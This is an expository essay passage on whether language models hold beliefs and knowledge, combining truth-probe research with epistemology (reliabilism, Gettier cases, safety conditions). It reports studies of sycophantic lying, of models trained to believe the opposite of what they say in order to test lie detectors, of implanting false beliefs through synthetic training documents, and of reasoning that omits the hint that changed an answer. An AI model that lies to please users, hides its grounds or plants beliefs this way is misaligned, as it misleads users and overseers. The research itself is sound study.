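Marks and Tegmark provided stronger evidence in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They trained probes on sentences about whether one number is larger or smaller than another, then tested them on sentences about the meanings of Spanish words. In the two larger models they studied, the probes were right more than 95% of the time. They also checked that the probes weren't just detecting likely text. A model completing "The city of Paris is not in" rates "France" as the most likely country, although that makes the sentence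 false. Across negated sentences about cities, truth and likelihood had a correlation of −0.63, so a probe that detected only likely text would do badly on them.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses a representation of truth. They took a direction from sentences about cities and added it to the model's activations while the model judged false sentences about Spanish words. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false sentences "true" as confidently as real truths, the effect was 0.85. Subtracting the direction from true sentences had an effect of 0.97. But a direction taken from likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with truth, still scored 0.70 when added and 0.54 when subtracted. This may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish sentences. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that the model uses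 a representation of truth than the first two results suggest.

### Where the probes fail

Some early probes failed when the word "not" was added to a sentence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a published probe and found that it correctly classified about 83% of plain sentences about scientific facts but only 41% of negated ones, such as "The Earth doesn't orbit the Sun", where guessing would have scored about 50%. When they trained new probes on the plain versions of the same facts and on negated sentences about companies, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%, depending on the layer.

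A score below 50% means that the probe was systematically detecting something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it may have been detecting how closely words are associated. "Earth", "orbit" and "Sun" are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so a probe that detects association gets the plain sentences right and the negated ones wrong.

Later work has mostly solved this problem for simple sentences. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) built a classifier to handle negation, and it reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of a model and found that how well a probe handles negation depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain sentences about cities almost always ranked false negated sentences above true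 ones. By the middle layers, it ranked them well. Depth can't fully explain the problem, since Levinstein and Herrmann had used late layers. The model may matter too. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suggested that success depends more on which model researchers probe than on which probe they use.

Other failures have proved harder to remove. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, found that probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but not to specialised subjects, where the directions were close to perpendicular. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject the same and made the task harder. They trained a probe on sentences of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by two cities, and tested it on lists of five. It ranked a random true sentence above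 a random false one 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe trained on the longer lists did so 82% of the time, so the model contained information about which sentences were true, but in a different form.

This is a failure of uniformity, though perhaps a less worrying one than it sounds. A person who reads a sentence about five cities doesn't have a stored opinion on it either, and has to count. The models in this study had at most 9 billion parameters and couldn't write out their working, so they may not have formed a view by the end of the sentence.

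In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used a larger model and more kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they almost completely failed, scoring about 0.55, on what the study calls sycophantic lying. To produce it, the researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie.

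Some of these may not have been lies. Someone who thinks the answer is B, and then hears from a mathematician that it is A, may sincerely change her mind. If the model did the same, a probe for belief should classify its new answer as true, and the low score would not be a fault in the probe. The study treats the model's first answer as its belief throughout, so its results can't show whether the model lied or changed its mind.

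Ying and colleagues found a direction that worked for every kind of truth and lying they tried, by training on all of them together. But when they steered a smaller model along such a general direction on factual questions, the probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one fell by about 7% on average, while directions specific to one subject raised it by about 5%. The general direction therefore meets the uniformity criterion well but the use criterion poorly. A model may contain a representation of truth that researchers can extract but that has little effect on its answers.

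The hardest test of a lie detector uses a model that believes the opposite of what it says. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models and confirmed their beliefs from their written reasoning. When a prompt told models to lie, detectors that read activations or output probabilities had worked better on more capable models, but they did much worse on these 13. A second AI that read the written reasoning still scored 82%, partly because Cooney had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

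### Facts implanted by training

Another approach is to give a model a new belief and test how widely the model applies it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) picked a false claim, for example that cakes bake best at 450°F (the usual figure is 350°F), and had an AI write tens of thousands of documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took it for granted. They then trained a model on 40,000 of these, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried stating the claim in a prompt and editing the model's weights directly.

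They measured the depth of the resulting belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** does the model apply the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget?
- **Robustness:** does it keep to the claim when a second AI argues against it for four turns, or when the prompt warns that its training included something false?
- **Internal representation:** do truth probes classify the claim as true?

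Prompting did well on generality, but prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure. Direct editing did badly on all three measures. Training on documents did well on all three for most claims, though the results depended on how plausible the claim was. Invented events from after the model's original training took hold easily, since the model had learned nothing that contradicted them. Invented events from before that date mostly took hold too, as did subtle technical falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Claims that contradict basic science were fragile.

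One model trained on the claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F still answered 450°F even though its reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice. Asking this model to reason for longer made almost no difference across six implanted claims.

A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law (the real law is an inverse square) behaved less consistently. It used the false law to solve physics problems, but when shown a text stating that law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the error. The three accounts of belief describe this model differently. On one, it may have stored both laws and retrieved a different one for each task. On another, it may partly believe the false law, with no further fact about its belief to discover. On the third, an interpretationist can predict its behaviour only by specifying its task, so "it believes the inverse cube law" explains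 that behaviour poorly.

The results depended on which probe the researchers used. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the implanted claims as true, and the facts those claims had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. It caught most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events from after the model's original training and three of the five from before it. Even when the probe caught a claim, that doesn't prove the model disbelieved it. The artificial documents used more words of surprise than normal web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

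Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a single model accept any claim they put in a marked place in its prompt. They counted a success only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model did so 9% of the time. After training on documents about 100 other false claims, with each document's claim in the marked place, it did so 65% of the time, and with 10,000 claims, 86%. The trained model was easier to argue out of its claims than one trained on a single claim in the usual way.

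Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that the model behaves as if it believes. Behaviour is weak evidence here, because training a model not to mention its source could produce either belief or concealment. So they also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a readout of the model's middle layers. These words showed up strongly when the original model read a false claim, but hardly at all in the trained model. This is evidence for belief over concealment, at least in the small models they tested.

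### The view that models only rank continuations

Quattrociocchi and colleagues reject talk of belief altogether, holding that a language model lacks "any internal mechanisms for forming, holding, or revising beliefs at all". They describe text generation as a random walk through a graph whose nodes are pieces of text and whose connections are probabilities. On their account, the model can separate likely continuations from unlikely ones but has no internal means of telling true from false. It keeps giving the same answer when that answer lies in a dense region of the graph.

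The graph fairly describes a model's output, but not how the model arrives at the probabilities. A chess game is also a path through a graph of positions, and that doesn't show that the players had no plans. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things because it helped them do so. A system trained to predict text might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict.

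*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way a language model can come to separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. Someone who writes that the Earth is flat will probably get other things wrong too, so a model that detects the first error can better predict the rest of the text. The very small model in the study first memorised facts and later developed a direction in its internal representations that separated true from false statements, which improved its predictions.

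Something inside a model therefore does separate true from false for simple factual sentences. Probes find a difference that isn't just likelihood, and changing it can change the model's answers. There is also good evidence that models can hold beliefs. The cake model applied its false temperature to new tasks and defended it against objections, which is most of what people mean by holding a belief.

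Quattrociocchi and colleagues have a stronger case about revising beliefs. The researchers changed the cake model's belief by retraining it, and further reasoning rarely changed it back. Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely reversed a view it had settled on early in its reasoning. Someone who cannot be moved by good objections still has beliefs, but maintains them poorly. The evidence is also weaker for subjects further from simple facts, as the counting sentences show. Overall, it supports attributing belief-like states to these models on some subjects, but not assuming that every fluent sentence reflects one.

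### Judging claims without attributing beliefs

People can often judge a model's claim without settling whether the model believes it, as *The Polite Liar* does with a model's claim that a parcel will arrive on Tuesday. The paper denies that models have beliefs, but its approach doesn't depend on that denial, because a person who made up a delivery date would deserve the same criticism whatever she believed.

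This is enough for deciding whether to rely on a particular answer, but it is less useful for predicting behaviour or fixing a fault. Suppose two models tell a baker to set the oven to 450°F, one because of a line in its prompt and the other because of its training. Their claims are equally false. But deleting the line will correct the first model, while the second will keep recommending 450°F and may write that temperature into the software of an unattended oven.

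## What could justify an AI's beliefs

Suppose a user asks a language model when the chemist Emil Harstad, an invented figure, was born. The model correctly answers "1846". It didn't search the web, and it can't identify where it learned the date.

An AI's correct answer could still be a lucky guess, and philosophers disagree about what would make it more than that. Their theories are about beliefs, but most of the arguments apply to claims too.

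### Evidence and reliability

Evidentialists say that a justified belief must fit the believer's evidence. Many of them take this evidence to be her experiences, or how things seem to her, because she can notice these by reflection. Reliabilists instead say that a justified belief must come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs, even if the believer has no idea that it does.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave reliabilism its standard form. In *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), he looked for beliefs that met the conditions of older theories but were plainly unjustified. In one example, a man believes a very complex mathematical truth because of confused reasoning. Such a truth could not have been false, so anyone who believes it is bound to be right, but his belief is still unjustified. Goldman concluded that justification depends on what causes a belief. He left open whether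 a justified believer can state her justification.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) sets out his theory in two principles, which run roughly as follows:

1. If a reliable process produces a belief without drawing on other beliefs, the belief is justified.
2. If a process derives a belief from other beliefs, the new belief is justified provided that the old ones were justified and the process is conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly gives true results when it starts from truths.

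Seeing a tree falls under the first principle, and deduction falls under the second. Goldman set no exact success rate, but the rate has to be well above 50%.

Like a language model, people often can't say where they learned something. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes someone who read a fact years ago in a reliable source and has forgotten which. Asked why she believes it, she can only say "I just do", yet her belief seems justified. Reliabilists can easily explain why, since reading good sources and remembering what they say is a reliable process. Evidentialists have to find evidence that she has now, and might point to her feeling of remembering the fact. It is unclear what would serve as that evidence in a language model.

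Evidentialists don't have to tie evidence to feelings or introspection, as Beddor (2026) notes in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. They could count as evidence whatever state inside the model links Harstad to 1846. But then they must explain why that state supports "1846" rather than "1847", and the obvious explanation, that such states usually accompany correct dates, is a reliabilist one.

Evidentialism is easier to apply when the evidence is in the prompt. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models answered accurately and with high confidence when given evidence that fitted the question, and with low confidence when the evidence was irrelevant. It treats this as a test of whether models believe their own answers. The prompt for the Harstad answer contained no such evidence.

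Some writers on AI think reliability isn't enough to justify a belief. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) defends requiring reasons that the believer can reflect on, because reflective knowledge explains how human knowledge accumulates and reliability alone does not. Citations are useful because they let other people check sources and trace mistakes, but it doesn't follow that every answer without one is unjustified.

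### How justifications fit together

If the model defends "1846" by adding that Harstad took his doctorate in 1869 at the age of 23, the user can ask what supports those claims, and then what supports the answer to that. The chain of reasons must go on forever, go round in a circle, or stop somewhere. Foundationalists think it stops at basic beliefs, which are justified without support from other beliefs. Coherentists think that beliefs are justified by supporting one another as a set. (A coherentist about justification can still accept that truth is a match with the facts.)

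Laurence BonJour, an American critic of foundationalism, asked what could stop the chain. An experience that represents the world as being a certain way seems to need justification itself, but if it represents nothing, it is hard to see how it could justify anything. Reliabilists avoid this dilemma by holding that a basic belief can be justified by the process that caused it rather than by a further reason. On their version of foundationalism, the model's belief about the date could be basic if the model recalled the date without inferring it from anything else. The belief would then be justified if the model's recall is reliable enough.

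The usual objection to coherentism is that beliefs can support one another and all be false. A coherentist would ask the model more questions about Harstad. If its answers give his death as 1911, at the age of 65, they fit a birth in 1846. But once "1846" appears in a conversation, the model may generate later figures to match it, so the user should ask each question in a separate conversation. Even then, the agreement is weak evidence if every figure comes from the same unreliable biography.

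### The case for reliabilism about AI

Reliabilism suits AI systems because it doesn't require consciousness or introspection. Its defenders apply it to people who can't explain their success. A standard example is the chicken-sexer, who can tell male chicks from female ones but doesn't know how she does it. If she counts as knowing a chick's sex, then a model's inability to explain how it recalls a fact doesn't rule out its knowing that fact.

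Reliability is also easier to measure in a model than in a person. Reliabilists have long struggled to say whether it means a process's actual record or the record it would have if it were used more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a blind man who gains perfect sight, mistakes a stuffed cat for a real one and dies of fright. His new vision was reliable, even though the only belief it produced was false. Researchers can test how a model would have done, instead of guessing, by putting thousands more questions to identical copies.

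However, a score can go out of date even if the model doesn't change. For example, a model's recall of who holds public office becomes less reliable with every election after its training ends.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that in language models plausibility becomes "a functional surrogate for justification". They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which people get fluent answers without the work of checking them. A reliabilist can agree that fluency doesn't indicate justification, since models are equally fluent on subjects where they are often wrong. But a process that picks plausible answers may still be reliable on subjects where the plausible answer is usually true, and testing can show which subjects those are.

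### Which success rate counts

Suppose testers put 10,000 questions to the model. They could describe the process behind the Harstad answer in at least three ways:

| Description of the process | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| This model | 95% |
| This model on chemistry | 90% |
| This model on obscure chemists' dates | 40% |

All three descriptions are correct, but the answer looks justified under the first two and unjustified under the last. An even narrower description, "this model on Harstad's year of birth", has a success rate of 100%, because the answer happens to be right. If testers always used the narrowest description, an answer would be justified exactly when it was true.

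Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, illustrate the problem with Smith, who looks out of her window and sees a maple tree. The process that forms her belief can be described as using her eyes, as identifying a tree by the shape of its leaves, or as identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. People generally do the last of these badly, though here the obstruction is glass. Conee and Feldman demand a general rule for choosing the description, rather than a choice made case by case to get the desired verdict. The rule must also fit sensible judgments about which beliefs are justified, and it can't bring in evidentialism by sorting processes into "belief based on adequate evidence" and the rest. They thought the prospects of finding such a rule were "worse than bleak".

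One proposal is to use ordinary people's descriptions of how a belief was formed. Martin Jönsson showed people television clips in which a character reaches a conclusion, and asked how the character had done so. For 12 of the 16 questions, more than half of the participants chose the same verb. Their ratings of how reliable the methods were also correlated closely with other participants' ratings of how justified the beliefs were. But people would probably say that an AI "remembered" its belief about Harstad, and they would say the same of its belief about the capital of France. Conee and Feldman raise the same problem with "glancing", since a glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the yard, but not a belief about how many leaves it has.

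Jack Lyons looks to cognitive science instead. He takes the relevant process to be the algorithm that produced the belief, together with the values of any factors that systematically affect how it works, such as lighting in the case of vision. For a model's recall, one important factor is probably how often a fact appeared in training. This favours the 40% figure, since obscure chemists appear less often. It also explains why the process shouldn't be described as "this model on a Tuesday", since the day of the week has no systematic effect on recall.

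James Beebe proposes to keep dividing a process until no further division makes a statistical difference. Chemistry questions would have to be split, because the model does much worse on those about obscure dates. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson object that this rule either fails to pick out a single process or keeps dividing until a belief counts as reliably formed whenever it is true, and only then. Juan Comesaña argues instead that evidentialists face the same problem, because they need to say when a belief is based on the evidence, and he thinks they can't do so without describing a process. If he is right, the problem gives no reason to prefer evidentialism, but it is still unsolved.

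The 40% figure is the best of the three guides to the Harstad answer. Obscurity affects how well the model recalls a date, and testers can judge how obscure a chemist is before they know whether the answer is right. So the answer is probably unjustified, although it is true. More testing could change that verdict. If the model got 90% of dates right for obscure chemists with an encyclopedia entry, and Harstad had one, the answer would look much better justified.

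### Reliable without any sign of it

BonJour argued in 1980 that reliability is not enough for justification. He imagined Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence for or against having it. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the US president is in New York. BonJour thought it irrational for Norman to keep this belief, since as far as Norman knows, he has no way of finding out where the president is.

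Keith Lehrer's character Truetemp has what he thinks is routine surgery, during which a doctor secretly implants a device that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. He comes to believe that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside, and he never checks. A language model with excellent recall and no information about how accurate it has been would be in much the same position.

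Some reliabilists accept that Norman and Truetemp are justified. Lyons says they are not, because a justified belief that doesn't rest on inference must come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, and Truetemp's implant did not. A model's recall might pass this test, since it comes from training. But engineers can copy a trained model onto a new machine in minutes, and it would be odd if the copy, which never learned anything itself, were less justified than the original. Beddor raises a similar doubt about Lyons's requirement, using the example of an alien whose species evolved clairvoyance but who got hers from radioactive waste shortly after birth. He thinks her beliefs are as justified as her relatives'.

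Goldman himself replied in 1986 that Norman does have evidence against his power, because if he were clairvoyant, he would surely have noticed by now that his hunches kept turning out right. Beddor tests this reply with a clairvoyant baby, who has had no time to notice anything, and finds the baby's belief justified. Goldman's reply fits language models well, because their training text contains many reports of language models inventing dates. A model therefore has reason to doubt its recall of an obscure date, even if that recall is in fact good. Its developers could remove the doubt by giving it its test scores.

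Reliabilists need an account of how counterevidence defeats a belief. Goldman proposed that a belief is defeated if the believer could have used another reliable process that would have led her to give it up. Suppose a visitor to a gallery sees a red sculpture, and an attendant tells her that it is white but lit by a red light. Believing attendants is a reliable process, so Goldman's account correctly counts her belief as defeated. Then the curator tells her that the attendant was thinking of another exhibit. Her belief now seems justified again, but Goldman's account still counts it as defeated because the attendant is still generally reliable. Cases like this are a good argument for combining the two theories, so that a justified belief needs both a reliable source and the support of the believer's total evidence.

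### Unreliable through no fault of its own

Stewart Cohen argued in 1984 that reliability is not necessary for justification either. In Beddor's version of the case, Renée's life seems ordinary to her, but a deceiving demon causes all her experiences. When she seems to see a tree, there is no tree. Descartes used such a demon to ask how anyone can know that she is not deceived. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* distinguishes that question from Cohen's, which is whether the victim's beliefs are justified. Renée's perception is unreliable, so reliabilists seem to imply that her beliefs are unjustified, yet she responds to her experiences as sensibly as anyone else.

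The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose developers train two copies of one design, one on an ordinary library and the other on a library in which a forger has moved every chemist's birth date forward by ten years. The copies learn equally well. The second outputs 1856 as Harstad's birth year.

One reply is that Renée is unjustified but has an excuse. A driver whose speedometer reads 59 when she is doing 61 has broken a 60 limit, but nobody would blame her. Beddor finds this reply incomplete because Renée seems to believe what she should, and it would be strange to advise her to believe that there is no tree.

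Another reply is that we should judge a process by how it performs in normal conditions, meaning those in which it can fulfil its function. Vision's function is to track nearby objects, and it does this well where there are no demons. Whether this reply helps the second model depends on whether training gave its recall the function of getting dates right or only of predicting text. If its function was only to predict text, the forged library counts as normal conditions.

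Goldman later distinguished two kinds of justification. A belief is strongly justified if the process behind it really is reliable, and weakly justified if the believer's community regards the process as reliable and she has no reason to disagree. A similar distinction seems right for AI. A historian who wants Harstad's date needs a process that really is reliable, so it doesn't help her that the second model learned well. An engineer looking for the fault does need to know this, because it means the library needs fixing.

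### Training text as testimony

If training on text counts as being told things, a model's recalled answers are justified only if hearers are entitled to believe what they are told. Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought hearers are entitled to trust a speaker unless they have reason for doubt. His contemporary David Hume thought they need independent reasons for trust, such as their own experience that such speakers are usually right.

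On Reid's view, the model is justified in believing Harstad's date unless it has reason to doubt it. Hume's view is harder to satisfy for a model trained only on text, which has no independent experience of whether writers tell the truth and can only compare texts with other texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case from Jonathan Vogel, in which a driver called Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge. Each time it reads "full", she notes that the tank is full, and from these matches she concludes that the gauge is very accurate, even though her only information about the tank came from the gauge. A model that rated an encyclopedia by its agreement with facts learned from that encyclopedia would make the same mistake. Texts by writers who worked separately are a better check, and experiments are better still.

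Sanford Goldberg argues that a hearer's justification also depends on the speaker's. If a witness didn't see an event well enough to be justified in her belief about it, a friend who believes her report is unjustified too, however carefully he listened. On this view, the process behind a model's answer includes the research done by the people who wrote its training text. If a model perfectly recalls dates from a carelessly researched biography, it still isn't justified in believing them.

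People can also decide not to believe a speaker. Pre-training has no such step, because it rewards predicting a hoax just as much as predicting an encyclopedia. Developers make some of these judgments when they choose and clean the text. A model can also learn to tell true text from false, and it may then predict a hoax correctly without repeating it elsewhere. It is much less clear how far this affects its recall of a single date. *From Evidence to Belief* tested whether models respond to relevant evidence, but a hoax about Harstad's birth would be relevant too.

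### Tools and second opinions

An AI agent that is unsure of a fact can call a tool, but Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) warn in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* that the call adds no justification by itself. In one of their examples, an agent sends a patient's symptoms to an "expert" tool, which is only another language model. The tool guesses pneumonia, with a confidence of 0.65. The agent's software records the guess as an observation, so the agent can now state the diagnosis as a fact, although nobody has examined the patient further.

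Romanchuk and Bondar take the justification of a claim to consist of observations and of rules for drawing conclusions from them. A step improves it only by adding a new observation or a rule that someone has validated. They sort tools accordingly:

- **Observers**, such as sensors and database queries, report on the world.
- **Computations**, such as sorting a list, transform existing observations by fixed rules.
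- **Generators**, such as language models, produce new claims, which agents should not treat as observations.

The main result is that if software treats every tool's output as an observation, and lets observations raise the status of claims, then one model's claim can raise the status of another's without any new evidence from the world. Labelling the tools removes this circularity, which using a better model would not do.

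A laboratory instrument's purity reading depends on the sample. If the sample had been less pure, a working instrument would have given a lower figure. An AI model that hasn't seen the data lacks this connection, because it would have written the same sentence about the sample whatever was in the tube.

A second model helps to the extent that it draws on different observations, even if nobody can trace them, so Romanchuk and Bondar go too far if they mean that it can never help. Suppose two models each get 40% of obscure chemists' dates right, err independently, and spread their mistakes evenly over ten wrong years. Both will be right 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and both will give the same wrong year 3.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 10). When they agree, they are therefore right about 82% of the time (16 ÷ 19.6). If both learned from the same texts and always give the same answer, that answer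 is still right only 40% of the time.

Calling a database of chemists' dates an "observer" can also mislead, because the person who entered the dates may have copied them from a language model.

### Whether the written reasoning is the real ground

Having good grounds for a belief is different from believing something because of them. Beddor imagines that Hercule Poirot has ample evidence that the groundskeeper killed the duchess, but believes it because his ouija board told him. Poirot's belief is unjustified even though his evidence supports it. A model's written reasoning looks like a statement of its grounds, but if something else produced the answer, the answer has the same defect as Poirot's belief, even if the written argument is sound.

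Researchers look for such cases by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint in the prompt, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint made the difference, and an honest account of its reasoning would include the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed their answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. A 2025 test found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

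These percentages are less exact than they look, because three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. In a rougher count based on keywords, the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their preliminary reasoning but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Someone who reads only the final answer will therefore often see an argument that leaves out the hint that changed the model's answer.

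Another test is to damage the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions from small models, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. One model, Gemma, ended with a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. Because the kinds of planted error varied, Jia and Mu also compared numerical errors alone. These led to wrong answers 64.5% of the time on difficult arithmetic, about 16 times the rate on school problems.

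Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends on its written reasoning on hard tasks but not on easy ones. Their evidence is better for the hard tasks, because a model that ignores an error in its reasoning may still be using the correct steps. A careful person who reads "2 + 3 = 7" halfway through a solution will also ignore it and carry on. Still, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites similar findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and that it can be "performative" when the model has already settled on an answer.

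Recalling a date is an easy task in this sense, since the model either has the date or doesn't. Suppose a user asks why it gave 1846 as Harstad's birth year, and it replies that he took his doctorate in 1869 at the age of 23. She has learned little about how the model reached the date, because it wrote the argument afterwards. But she now has two claims she can look up, and if they are right, she has a good reason to accept the date.

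## When a true and justified belief still falls short of knowledge

In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper arguing that a belief can be true and justified without being knowledge. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

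In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, so his conclusion is true. It is also justified, because he had strong evidence about Jones and reasoned correctly from it. But he doesn't know it, because he counted only Jones's coins and it is his own that make the conclusion true.

Philosophers had told such stories long before Gettier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one from Dharmottara, who wrote in India around 770. People looking for water on a hot day see a mirage, walk towards it, and find real water there under a rock.

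### An AI version

Imagine a ferry company that sets each day's sailings according to bookings and posts them on its website. A visitor asks an AI system when the last ferry leaves tonight. The system reads the time on the company's page and answers "21:40". The page is nearly always right, but it stopped updating a week ago and still shows last week's sailings. By coincidence, tonight's last ferry also leaves at 21:40.

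The answer is true, and it is justified under both of the main theories of justification. It fits the system's evidence, and reading the company's page mostly gives true answers. But the visitor catches her ferry only because two days' timetables happened to match.

An examiner who marks only final answers can't detect this kind of luck, so some researchers look at the working too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had three models each answer 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and set out their reasoning in numbered steps. Of 99 questions the researchers reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense. Reading the working wouldn't help much with the ferry, though, because a careful person would also open the official page and read the last row.

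### No false premises

An obvious repair is to add a fourth condition to truth, belief and justification: the believer must not have inferred the belief from anything false. Smith inferred his conclusion from the false belief that Jones would get the job, so this condition correctly rules it out as knowledge.

The condition that a belief must not rest on a false premise is harder to apply to the ferry case. If the system reasoned "This is tonight's timetable, and the last sailing is at 21:40", it relied on a falsehood. If it read off the time without considering the date, there may be no false premise. The system's written reasoning may not show which happened, because models often leave out what actually produced an answer.

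Other cases involve no false premise. In an example from Alvin Goldman, Henry drives through a county full of fake barns, which look real from the road, and happens to look at the only real barn. He correctly believes that it is a barn, but most philosophers deny that he knows it. An AI system could be in the same position if ten websites looked like the ferry company's, nine were fakes with invented times, and the system happened to open the real one.

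The condition may also rule out too much. In an example from the philosopher Ted Warfield, a speaker with 100 handouts counts 53 people in a room and concludes that he has enough. There are actually 52. His conclusion rests on a false premise, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts.

### Sensitivity

Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge has to track the truth, which requires a belief to be sensitive. A belief is sensitive if the believer, using the same method, would not have held it had it been false. If tonight's last ferry had left at 20:30, the page would still have shown 21:40, and the system would still have given that time. Its answer is therefore insensitive and, on Nozick's account, isn't knowledge.

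Most epistemologists now reject this condition because of what it implies about deception. When the page is working properly, the system's answer is sensitive, because the page would show a different time if the ferry left at a different time. But the system may also believe that the page isn't a perfect forgery that gives the wrong time. That belief is insensitive, because the system would still hold it if the page were such a forgery. By Nozick's test, then, the system can know that the last ferry leaves at 21:40 without knowing that the page isn't a forgery that wrongly says 21:40. This is hard to accept, because if the ferry does leave at 21:40, a page that says so isn't wrong. Nozick accepted it anyway, and denied that people always know what they can see follows from what they know.

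The condition also fails for mathematics. The number 84 is necessarily divisible by 7, so it makes no sense to ask what a system would have believed if it were not. This gap is serious because some of the most impressive achievements of AI systems are proofs.

### Safety

In 1999, Ernest Sosa reversed Nozick's condition by asking whether the proposition would be true if the believer came to believe it. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false. Philosophers usually spell this out with possible worlds, which are ways things might have been. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one, and a belief is safe if it is true in all the close worlds where the believer forms it in the same way.

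The ferry answer is unsafe because a few cancelled bookings would have moved tonight's last sailing to 20:30, and the system would still have answered 21:40. Safety also avoids the trouble with forgeries. If nobody forges ferry timetables, a world with a forged page isn't close, so the system can know that the page is genuine.

The safety condition rules out beliefs that could easily have been false, but a belief can be safe even if the person could easily have failed to form it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* gives the example of someone who sees a car coming down the road. She might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car, but that doesn't make her belief unsafe.

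The main defenders of safety disagree about how much it requires. Sosa's condition concerns only the proposition the person believes. Duncan Pritchard allows a few errors in less close worlds, but none in the closest ones. Timothy Williamson allows no error in any close world, and he also counts errors about similar propositions reached by similar methods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the wider requirement with Pat, who believes whatever she reads on cards drawn from a hat. The first card says oranges are fruits, and the next says America is a province of Australia. Although Pat could not easily have been wrong about oranges, her method could easily have given her a different, false belief.

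This matters in the example of the ten websites if the nine fakes all give times other than 21:40. Had the system opened one of them, it would have believed a different time, so it would not have believed 21:40 falsely. Sosa's condition therefore seems to count its answer as safe, while Williamson's counts it as unsafe, which is the better result. Williamson's wider condition also works for mathematics. A system that guesses that 7 is a factor of 84 could not have been wrong about 7, but it might easily have guessed 5, which is not a factor.

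Juan Comesaña denies that knowledge requires safety. In his example, Judy directs guests to a Halloween party that the host will move if Michael turns up. One guest nearly comes in a realistic Michael costume but changes his mind. Judy gives him the right directions, and he seems to know where the party is, although he could easily have been misled. A defender of safety can reply that the possible world where the guest wears the costume isn't close in the relevant way, but then has to explain which similarities count. Reliabilists face a similar difficulty in choosing how to describe a belief-forming process.

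### Virtue and skill

Virtue epistemologists ask why a belief is true. In his later work, Sosa compares knowing to archery. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if the archer shot skilfully, and apt if it hits the target because of that skill. If one gust blows a skilful shot off course and another blows it back, the shot is accurate and adroit but not apt. Sosa holds that knowledge is apt belief. In the ferry example, the system read the page skilfully, but its answer was right only because two timetables matched, so the answer falls short of knowledge.

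The case of the ten websites is less clear. Once the system has opened the real page, it gets the time right through its skill at reading, so its answer looks apt. But if the relevant skill includes choosing a trustworthy page, a system that picked one at random didn't use that skill.

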